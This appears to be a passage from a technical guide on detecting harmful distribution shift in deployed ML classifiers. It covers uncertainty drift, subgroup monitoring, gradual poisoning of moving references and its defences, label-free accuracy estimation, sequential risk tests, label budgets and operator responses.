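Uncertainty sometimes falls as the model fails. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined supply chain records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each order, a model produced a set of possible answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time. The table shows how much less often the set included the right answer after July 2020 than from February to July, and how the model's entropy changed.

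| What the model predicted | Fall in coverage, percentage points | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 77.1 | −1.98 |
| Shipping conditions | 71.6 | −0.75 |
| Sales group | 71.2 | −1.27 |
| Shipping point | 18.5 | +0.47 |
| Plant | 10.6 | +0.18 |
| Delivery terms | 8.5 | +0.36 |
| Sales office | 0.1 | +0.03 |

A monitor that checked only for rising entropy could have detected the milder failures, but it would have missed the three worst ones. Lee attributes those three to heavy reliance on a single feature. For shipping conditions and sales group, that feature was the sales document number, and almost none of the later numbers had appeared in training. This may not be the whole explanation, because coverage fell by at most two points in a comparison that used only pre-pandemic data, even though most document numbers were presumably new then too.

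In a simpler example, Solozobov added heavy noise to three features of the 2013 Lending Club loans, and normalised entropy fell from 0.765 to 0.736. The model was a logistic regression, which applies the same weights to every loan, so the noise probably pushed many loans further from the decision boundary. Corrupted inputs can also raise or lower uncertainty in larger models. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models that answer questions about pictures sometimes became more confident in wrong answers when the images were damaged.

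Tests should therefore be two-sided, even though adding a second CUSUM for falls doubles the false alarm rate.

A fall in uncertainty may be harmless, so the operator needs other evidence to interpret it. The operator can check the share of feature values that never appeared in training, such as new document numbers or product codes, and the mix of predicted classes. If a model suddenly gives nearly every order the same payment terms, its confidence doesn't show that those predictions are correct.

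### Changes hidden by averages

A drift can be severe for a small group but barely move the overall mean. Suppose 5% of the example classifier's inputs come from one clinic, and their mean score rises by 0.02 a week while all other scores stay the same. The overall mean then rises by 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001 a week, which equals the running drift.

The clinic supplies five inputs a week. If its scores start with the same mean and spread as the rest, its weekly mean has a standard error of 0.10/√5, or about 0.045. A rise of three standard errors is 0.134, which the clinic's mean reaches in week 7. The overall mean takes until week 30 to rise by three of its own standard errors, and by then the clinic's mean is 1.00. (Entropy can be that high with three or more classes.) Ignoring noise, a CUSUM would raise an alarm in week 6 for the clinic's mean and in week 15 for the overall mean.

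Charting each group separately produces more false alarms, because the operator doesn't know in advance which group will drift and so has to chart them all. Dividing all inputs into groups of this size gives 20 charts. With a limit of three standard errors, each chart raises a false alarm about once in 741 weeks, so together they raise one about every 37 weeks. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 75%. Raising the limit to 3.82 standard errors brings the combined rate back to that of a single chart with a limit of three.

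| What the operator monitors | Limit, in standard errors | False alarms without drift | Weeks until the drift reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 3 | One in 741 weeks | 30 |
| 20 groups | 3 | One in 37 weeks | 7 |
| 20 groups | 3.82 | One in about 740 weeks | 9 |

Keeping false alarms as rare as before therefore delays detection by only two weeks. These figures depend on the mean of five scores being roughly normally distributed. If the scores are skewed, false alarms will be more frequent, and the operator should set the limits from past group means instead.

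Smaller groups are harder to monitor. If a group supplied only one input a week and worsened at the same rate, it would reach three standard errors in week 15, while the overall mean would take 150 weeks. Combining characteristics soon produces groups this small, since ten hospitals, five age bands and two sexes make 100 groups.

Counting high scores can help when the operator hasn't defined the right groups. After 12 weeks, more than half of the clinic's inputs score above 0.63, the threshold of the single-input alarm, so the expected number of flags has risen from one a week to 3.6. If the same overall drift were spread evenly across all inputs, the expected number would be below 1.4 a week. The operator can also check what the flagged inputs have in common.

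*A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024) found the same weakness in common drift detectors. It added noise to groups of different sizes in artificial data, and the detectors noticed the change only when it affected a large share of the data. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) introduced DriftInspector, which monitors many groups at once. DriftInspector did better than the other methods tested when drift affected a small group, and it was at least 100 times faster than running them on each group separately.

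### Gradual manipulation

A spammer or fraudster can also cause drift by deliberately changing inputs, and may know how the monitor works. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* distinguishes evasion, which changes the fraud while keeping the inputs looking normal, from poisoning, which corrupts what a system learns. Security researchers have long studied gradual poisoning of anomaly detectors that update themselves. The attacker submits inputs that are unusual but still acceptable, the detector updates its model of normal data to include them, and the next inputs can then be slightly more unusual.

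A moving reference is vulnerable to this, but how far an attacker can carry it depends on their share of the inputs. Suppose the monitor accepts scores up to 0.22 above the reference mean, and the reference consists of recently accepted inputs. The attacker always submits inputs just within the limit, while everyone else's scores still average 0.40. If the attacker's share is ν, the reference mean settles at

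0.40 + 0.22 × ν/(1 − ν)

If the attacker supplies 5% of the inputs, they can raise the reference by only about 0.012, because everyone else's inputs keep pulling it back. The rise is 0.055 with 20% of the inputs and 0.22 with half. If the attacker supplies all the inputs, nothing pulls the reference back, and the formula puts no limit on the rise.

A fraudster can exploit group-level monitoring. They may make only a tiny share of a bank's payments but every payment from one account. If the bank compares each account only with its own recent history, the fraudster controls all the reference data for that account.

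Several defences follow from this:

- Keeping a fixed reference alongside the moving one reveals the total change.
- Limiting how many reference examples can come from one sender, account or network reduces the attacker's share.
- Using the median instead of the mean reduces the effect of extreme scores. In the example, an attacker with 20% of the inputs could raise the median by about 0.032 instead of 0.055.
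- Holding new inputs back for a few weeks before they enter the reference gives staff time to find and remove fraudulent ones.

None of these defences stops an attacker who keeps the scores normal from the start. As the experiment with letters showed, someone who knows which score is monitored can choose very different inputs that produce the same values. Keeping the exact score secret makes this harder, as does monitoring several scores, since the attacker must then match all of them. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests that combinations of scores aimed at particular changes may be more robust, but presents this as speculation. Solozobov considers disagreement between different models the most promising signal of such attacks, though nobody has tested it at scale for this purpose.

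## Finding out whether the drift does harm, and responding

A drift alarm shows that uncertainty has changed, but not whether the model is making more errors. To find out, an operator has to identify the cause of the change and estimate the current error rate, usually with few labels. They need both to judge whether the model should stay in use.

### Triage after an alarm

The operator should first look for a fault in the data pipeline, because retraining can't repair one. A quick check is to run a few hundred stored raw inputs through the live system again. If their scores have changed, the software or the model has changed. If not, the operator can compare a sample of recent inputs with the records they came from, to check whether any values were lost on the way.

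An undiscovered fault can also ruin an estimate of the model's performance. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because a faulty lookup can't find some users' listening records and fills in zeros. The recorded data look similar, but in the second case the users are no more likely to leave than before.

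The researchers tested two ways of estimating performance without new labels. Reweighting gives a labelled reference example more weight if inputs like it have become more common. Pairing matches each live input to a labelled reference example and uses that example's label. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score.

| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Reweighting | Pairing |
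|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The lookup failed for half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate for only one of the causes. When both causes were present, an operator would have done better to assume that performance hadn't changed.

After ruling out a fault, the operator can work out which groups account for the rise. In week 15 of the running drift, when the CUSUM raises its alarm, the example classifier's mean score has risen from 0.40 to 0.415. Two earlier versions of the example both produce this rise:

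- The weak region's share of inputs has grown from 20% to 35%, while the mean score within each region has stayed the same. This adds 0.15 × (0.48 − 0.38), or 0.015.
- One clinic supplies 5% of the inputs, and its mean score has risen by 0.30. This adds 0.05 × 0.30, also 0.015.

The first is a known weakness. The model was already uncertain about this region in the training period, when its error rate was 25% there and 5% elsewhere. If those rates still hold, the overall error rate has risen from 9% to 12%. The second is a new problem, and the operator needs labels from the clinic to find out how serious it is.

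If no group stands out, the cause may be a particular feature. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) measures how the model's uncertainty changes when only some features shift. It then divides the total change among the features using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. This version of the paper's approach needs no labels.

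An operator who has labels can test for harm in particular groups. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, imagine a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. The small overall difference could hide a serious decline for some patients. Their method tests whether any group has suffered such a decline, and whether the cause is a shift towards harder inputs or a change in the outcomes for similar inputs. Users set a minimum group size and a minimum decline in advance, which prevents alarms about trivial changes.

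### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the highest class probability from each prediction. If a calibrated classifier makes four predictions with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.65, the average is 0.80, so about 80% of such predictions should be right. Average entropy can't be converted into accuracy this way, so an operator who monitors entropy should also store the highest probability.

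The same idea works for other measures of performance. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) describes the version in NannyML, an open-source monitoring library. Suppose a fraud detector gives four payments calibrated fraud probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and flags those above 0.5. On average, the two flagged payments should contain 1.5 frauds (0.9 + 0.6) and 0.5 false alarms, and the other two should contain 0.3 missed frauds. The estimated F1 score is 2 × 1.5 / (2 × 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.3), or 0.79.

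These estimates remain accurate under covariate shift if the model's probabilities are right for each kind of input. The right answers haven't changed, so averaging those probabilities over the new mix of inputs gives the new accuracy. But engineers usually check calibration only on average. Suppose a model has 80% confidence in each of its predictions for a set of scans, and is right on about 90% of the sharp half and 70% of the blurred half. The model is calibrated on the set as a whole, but if all live scans are blurred, the estimate stays at 80% while true accuracy falls to about 70%. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that calibration often fails in this way when a model moves to a new population.

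Under pure concept drift, the estimate doesn't change at all, however far the error rate rises.

An operator can correct for constant overconfidence by using only the change in confidence. If accuracy on the labelled reference set was 91%, and average confidence has since fallen from 95% to 92%, the corrected accuracy estimate is 88%.

In some applications, uncertainty is a better guide to accuracy than changes in the inputs. Van Heeswijk, a data scientist at the security company WithSecure, monitored a model that uses computers' activity to classify them as technical, non-technical or servers. The inputs changed noticeably over several months while accuracy stayed high, so a test on the inputs could have raised needless alarms. Average entropy followed the model's recall (the share of each class that it finds) more closely, and peaked when recall dropped suddenly around the turn of the year.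 Van Heeswijk cautions that the result may not hold in other applications.

### Following gradual drift in small steps

Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, developed a way to estimate accuracy under gradual drift. It also pairs live inputs with labelled examples, but in many small steps:

1. Start with a labelled batch from the reference period.
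2. When a new batch arrives, pair its inputs with those of the previous batch so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. This is an optimal transport problem.
3. Chain these pairings together, which links each live input to one or more of the original labelled examples.
4. Use the mix of their labels as an estimate of the right answer, and compare the model's prediction with it. If the model predicts "dog" for an input linked 90% to dogs and 10% to wolves, the estimated chance of an error is 10%.

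Pairing batches in small steps helps when the classes move a long way. If two classes of input slowly change places, for example, pairing the latest batch directly with the first would give most inputs the wrong label, but small steps can track each class as it moves.

The method assumes that inputs close together in consecutive batches have similar right answers. The error in its estimate is then at most

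Σ Lᵢ εᵢ

Here εᵢ is how far the inputs move in step i, and Lᵢ limits how quickly the right answers can vary with distance. If each weekly step adds 0.002, the estimated error rate could be off by up to 6 percentage points after 30 weeks. Pure concept drift breaks the assumption, because the answers change while the inputs don't move.

Since the error can build up, the method also measures the uncertainty of its error estimate. The standard deviation of the estimated error is 0.5 for an input linked equally to dogs and wolves, and zero for one linked only to dogs. When the average standard deviation over a batch exceeds 0.1, the software requests labels for the inputs with the highest standard deviations.

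The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy for three of the experiments, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first used two artificial crescent-shaped classes that rotated by 200° over 100 steps.

| Method | Rotating crescents | Digits rotated by 180° | Photographs, average of seven shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.353 | 0.493 | 0.095 |
| Direct pairing | 0.232 | 0.219 | 0.135 |
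| Pairing in small steps | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.054 |
| Small steps with requested labels | 0.023 | 0.072 | 0.049 |

On the crescents, the software requested labels for half a batch ten times in 100 steps, or about 5% of all inputs. Random selection required 23 requests. The advantage was smaller on photographs, where simpler methods did better on two of the seven shifts.

The most realistic test used American yearbook portraits. Koebler and colleagues trained a network to classify students as male or female on portraits from 1930 to 1934, then estimated its accuracy on portraits from 1936 to 2013. True accuracy was almost constant until 1966, then fell sharply and partly recovered by 1996. Only pairing in small steps revealed the fall. They suggest that hairstyles were one cause, because many male students around 1980 wore their hair much as women had around 1930. A model could easily be confident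 but wrong about such portraits, which would explain why estimates based on confidence failed.

### Disagreement between models

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced D3M, which signals when accuracy has probably fallen but doesn't estimate by how much. D3M is based on the idea that if several models fit the training data equally well but disagree about live inputs, at least one must be wrong, and the deployed model may be among those that are.

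1. Train a network whose last layer produces a distribution of outputs for each input. Sampling from this distribution gives many slightly different sets of predictions.
2. Draw random batches from held-out data. For each batch, find the sampled set of predictions that differs most from the model's usual predictions, and record the share of inputs on which they differ.
3. Compute the same maximum for each live batch, and raise an alarm if it is higher than, for example, 90% of the recorded values.

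Monitoring doesn't require the training data, which is useful for hospitals that can't keep patient records on every device. But the method's guarantees assume that the right answer for each input hasn't changed, so they don't cover concept drift. The sampled predictions also come from networks that differ only in their last layer, so they tend to agree. Nguyen and colleagues add randomness to counter this, but too much causes constant false alarms.

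With a 10% false alarm rate and batches of 50, D3M detected 99% of harmful shifts in microscope slides from different hospitals, 74% in a new set of everyday photographs, and 69% in heart disease records. The heart disease figure varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. An older method called Detectron, which needs the training data and further training during monitoring, detected 96%, 83% and 82% respectively.

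The researchers also trained a model to predict deaths among hospital patients admitted before 2018, then monitored it in half-year periods. Its performance barely declined, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and gradually increased the share of patients from other age groups in the test data, performance fell and D3M detected the shift. The method can ignore harmless changes over time, but there is less evidence that it detects slow, harmful ones early. It tests each batch separately, so it doesn't combine weak evidence from successive batches.

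### Monitoring errors as labels arrive

Methods without labels can't check their own assumptions, so an operator also needs some correct answers. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test whether the error rate has risen by more than a tolerance. They compute an upper bound U on the error rate in the reference period and a lower bound L on the average error rate since deployment. The alarm rule is

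L > U + tolerance

In one of their simulations, the upper bound from 1,000 labelled reference examples was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a similar margin, an error rate of 9% and a tolerance of 5 points, the example classifier's operator would need strong evidence that the live error rate exceeded 16.5% (9 + 2.5 + 5).

This test can ignore changes that do little harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas set a tolerance of ten percentage points for a network that reads handwritten digits, and altered the images in several ways. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently caused alarms, although people can still read shifted digits easily.

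Such a test can safely run after every new label. Repeating an ordinary test adds false alarms. When the researchers recomputed an ordinary confidence bound as data arrived, its false alarm rate soon exceeded the intended 10%. They instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at the same time with a stated probability. Each bound is wider, but the operator can check the result or stop the test at any time.

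The average error rate since deployment responds slowly to gradual drift. In the version of the running example where more inputs fall in the weak region, the error rate rises by 0.2 points a week. It reaches 12% in week 15, but the average since the drift began doesn't pass 12% until week 30. With a long stable period before the drift, the average since deployment would pass 12% even later.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current error rate instead of the average. Their method resembles the gamble in a conformal test martingale, but the bets are on errors. After each labelled prediction, the gambler's money changes by a factor of

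1 + λ(z − ε)

Here z is 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and λ sets the size of the bet. With ε = 0.10 and λ = 1, an error multiplies the money by 1.9 and a right answer multiplies it by 0.9. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average factor is 1. As with the martingale, the monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches 1/δ times its starting value. If the error rate never exceeds ε, the chance of a false alarm is at most δ, however often the operator checks.

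With δ = 0.10 and an error rate of 20%, the money typically reaches ten times its starting value after about 52 labels. At an error rate of 12%, even the best fixed bet needs about 1,100 labels, or 11 weeks if the example classifier's operator labels every input. In practice, the software adjusts the bet using earlier results.

Timans and colleagues tested the method on satellite images, with a model that outputs a set of possible land uses. They trained it on 11 years of images and monitored how often the set missed the right answer on images from the next five. The miss rate fell slightly at first and then rose sharply. Their method detected the rise sooner than the other methods that limited false alarms. A plain running average sometimes raised an alarm too early.

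### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Waiting for labels takes time, but an operator usually has plenty of unlabelled inputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses both. A second model, or the deployed model itself, supplies provisional labels for all inputs, and a few true labels correct the resulting bias:

Estimated error = provisional error on unlabelled inputs + (true error − provisional error on labelled inputs)

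Suppose a deployed model disagrees with a second model on 10% of 1,500 unlabelled inputs. On 100 labelled inputs, it disagrees with the second model on 9% but is wrong on 12%. The estimated error rate is 10% + (12% − 9%), or 13%.

The estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor. A poor model's provisional labels can make the estimate noisier, so the method gives them less weight when they have been less useful in the past. The method's limit on false alarms requires some true labels but doesn't depend on calibration.

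In one experiment, photographs became increasingly noisy, and each step provided one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs. The average error since the start passed the acceptable limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm around step 760, compared with 800 for true labels alone. In a test with a language model that answered questions, the error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and true labels alone at about 530. Stronger labelling models reduced the delay further, to about step 450 with GPT-4.1. The extra predictions help, but they don't replace a reasonable supply of labels.

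A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the photograph experiment. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues designed it, in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), for models that keep adjusting to unlabelled inputs. It flags a prediction as a likely error when 1 minus the highest class probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose it flags 12% of reference predictions, and these consist of 7% of all reference predictions that are right and 5% that are wrong. If it later flags 25% of live predictions, the estimated live error rate is at least 25% − 7%, or 18%.

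This doesn't need calibrated probabilities, only a score that separates errors from right answers well enough. But the share of flagged predictions that are right must not grow by more than the share of errors that the threshold misses. If fog makes a vehicle detector less confident but no less accurate, the method could raise a false alarm. In other conditions, its lower bound may be too conservative to reveal real harm, which probably explains the missing alarm.

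### How many labels an operator needs

Suppose a model's accuracy was 90%, and the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 87%, with a one-sided false alarm rate of 5%. For a single check, the number of randomly chosen labels is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.87 × 0.13)) / 0.03]² ≈ 670

In the normal distribution, 1.645 corresponds to the 5% false alarm rate and 0.842 to the 80% chance of detection. The operator would conclude that accuracy had fallen if the model got about 590 or fewer of the 670 right.

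The number of labels depends heavily on the size of the fall:

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Random labels needed |
|---|---|
| 89% | About 5,700 |
| 87% | About 670 |
| 85% | About 250 |
| 80% | About 70 |

These figures treat the original 90% as exact. If it was estimated from 2,500 labelled reference examples, detecting a fall to 87% would take almost 900 new labels. Checking repeatedly also takes more labels, because the test has to allow for every check.

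The example classifier receives only 100 inputs a week, so collecting 670 labels would take almost seven weeks even if every input were labelled. The drift continues during that time, and in week 15 the current error rate is 12% while the average over the latest seven weeks is 11.4%. This lowers the chance of detecting the rise to about 70%, compared with about 84% if all 700 labels reflected the current rate. A small service can therefore use labels to confirm a moderate decline only after it has lasted for some time, so the uncertainty score remains useful as an earlier warning.

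### Choosing which inputs to label

Labelling only the most uncertain inputs finds more errors per label, but it biases the accuracy estimate. Before the drift, the example classifier is wrong on 25% of inputs in its weak region and 9% overall. An operator who labelled only the weak region would estimate an accuracy of 75% instead of 91%. They would also miss any concept drift among the inputs the model is confident about.

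Reweighting removes the bias if the operator knows each input's chance of selection:

Estimated error rate = (1/N) Σ lossᵢ / πᵢ

The sum covers the labelled inputs, N is the total number of inputs in the period, lossᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the chance that the operator selects input i for labelling. Suppose 800 of 1,000 inputs are familiar and 200 are in the weak region, and the operator labels 100 of each. The chances are 1/8 and 1/2, so each labelled familiar input represents eight inputs and each labelled weak one represents two. If the labels reveal five errors among the familiar inputs and 25 among the weak ones, the estimate is (5 × 8 + 25 × 2)/1,000, or 9%, compared with 15% without weighting.

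Every input needs some chance of being selected for labeling, because weighting can't make up for a group with no labels. Very small chances are also a problem, because an error on an input with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 errors.

Favouring uncertain inputs may reduce labelling only modestly. For the example classifier, the best split puts a third of the labels in the weak region and needs about a sixth fewer labels than simple random sampling. Random sampling is also easier to carry out correctly. The limit on the error rate in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* holds only if inputs are sampled at random, either from all recent inputs or within groups chosen in advance.

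Koebler and colleagues request labels for the most uncertain inputs without reweighting them. Their method averages over all inputs and uses each label only to replace its estimate for that input. This avoids the bias described above, which comes from treating the labelled inputs as a sample of the whole batch. But the method doesn't correct wrong estimates that look certain.

### Responding to the evidence

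Before an alarm occurs, the team should decide whether the model may keep running while the evidence is unclear. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 12%, and a random sample of 100 recent inputs contains ten errors. The true rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 16%. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test would let the model continue, because it raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence of harm. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* instead computes an upper bound on the current error rate and hands predictions over to people when that bound exceeds the limit. The second rule is better suited to uses where an error could cause serious injury or loss, but it will interrupt the model often if there are too few labels.

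| Response | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and collect labels | Errors are cheap, or recent labels show an acceptable error rate | The drift may continue |
| Send cases to human review | Most errors occur among uncertain inputs | Takes staff time and misses confident errors |
| Restrict use | One identifiable group or type of input is responsible | The affected people lose the service |
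| Retrain | The change is lasting and there are enough new labels | Takes time and can't repair a data fault |
| Withdraw the model | Errors are serious and the team can't identify a safe use | The alternative may also make errors |

Human review is often a good temporary measure. In week 15, the example classifier's weak region receives 35 inputs. If reviewers handle all of them and make no mistakes, the overall error rate falls from 12% to about 3%. By week 30, however, they would have 50 cases a week to review. Review also produces labels for retraining, but only for the weak region, so the operator still needs labels for a random sample of the other inputs.

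If one clinic is responsible, the team can stop using the model there and keep using it elsewhere. Staff should keep recording the clinic's inputs and outcomes, because the team will need that data to solve the problem.

Retraining makes sense when the new conditions are likely to last. The team should check the new model on recent labelled data that it wasn't trained on, and rescore the reference set with it before restarting the monitor. Returning to an earlier version of the model is quicker, but it helps only if a recent update caused the problem, because an older model has no advantage on new kinds of input. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* also sets a minimum time between major changes, which gives the team time to see whether the last one worked.

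Withdrawing the model is appropriate when the possible harm is serious and neither review nor restriction would keep it within the limit. The team needs a fallback procedure that staff have practised, because staff may no longer be used to working without the model.

### A checklist for a monitoring set-up

A set-up is probably sound if all of the following are true:

- The reference scores are out-of-sample, and the same model and settings produced the live scores.
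- The reference set covers normal seasons and important groups, and the team keeps a fixed version of it.
- The team has measured the false alarm rate on past data, allowing for repeated tests and related inputs.
- The team has added a slow artificial drift to past scores and measured how long the monitor takes to detect it.
- The monitor adds up evidence over time and responds to falls in uncertainty as well as rises.
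- A random sample of live inputs, including confident predictions, regularly gets correct labels.
- The team has chosen the highest acceptable error rate and knows how many labels it needs to check it.
- A named person investigates each alarm and has the authority to restrict or withdraw the model.
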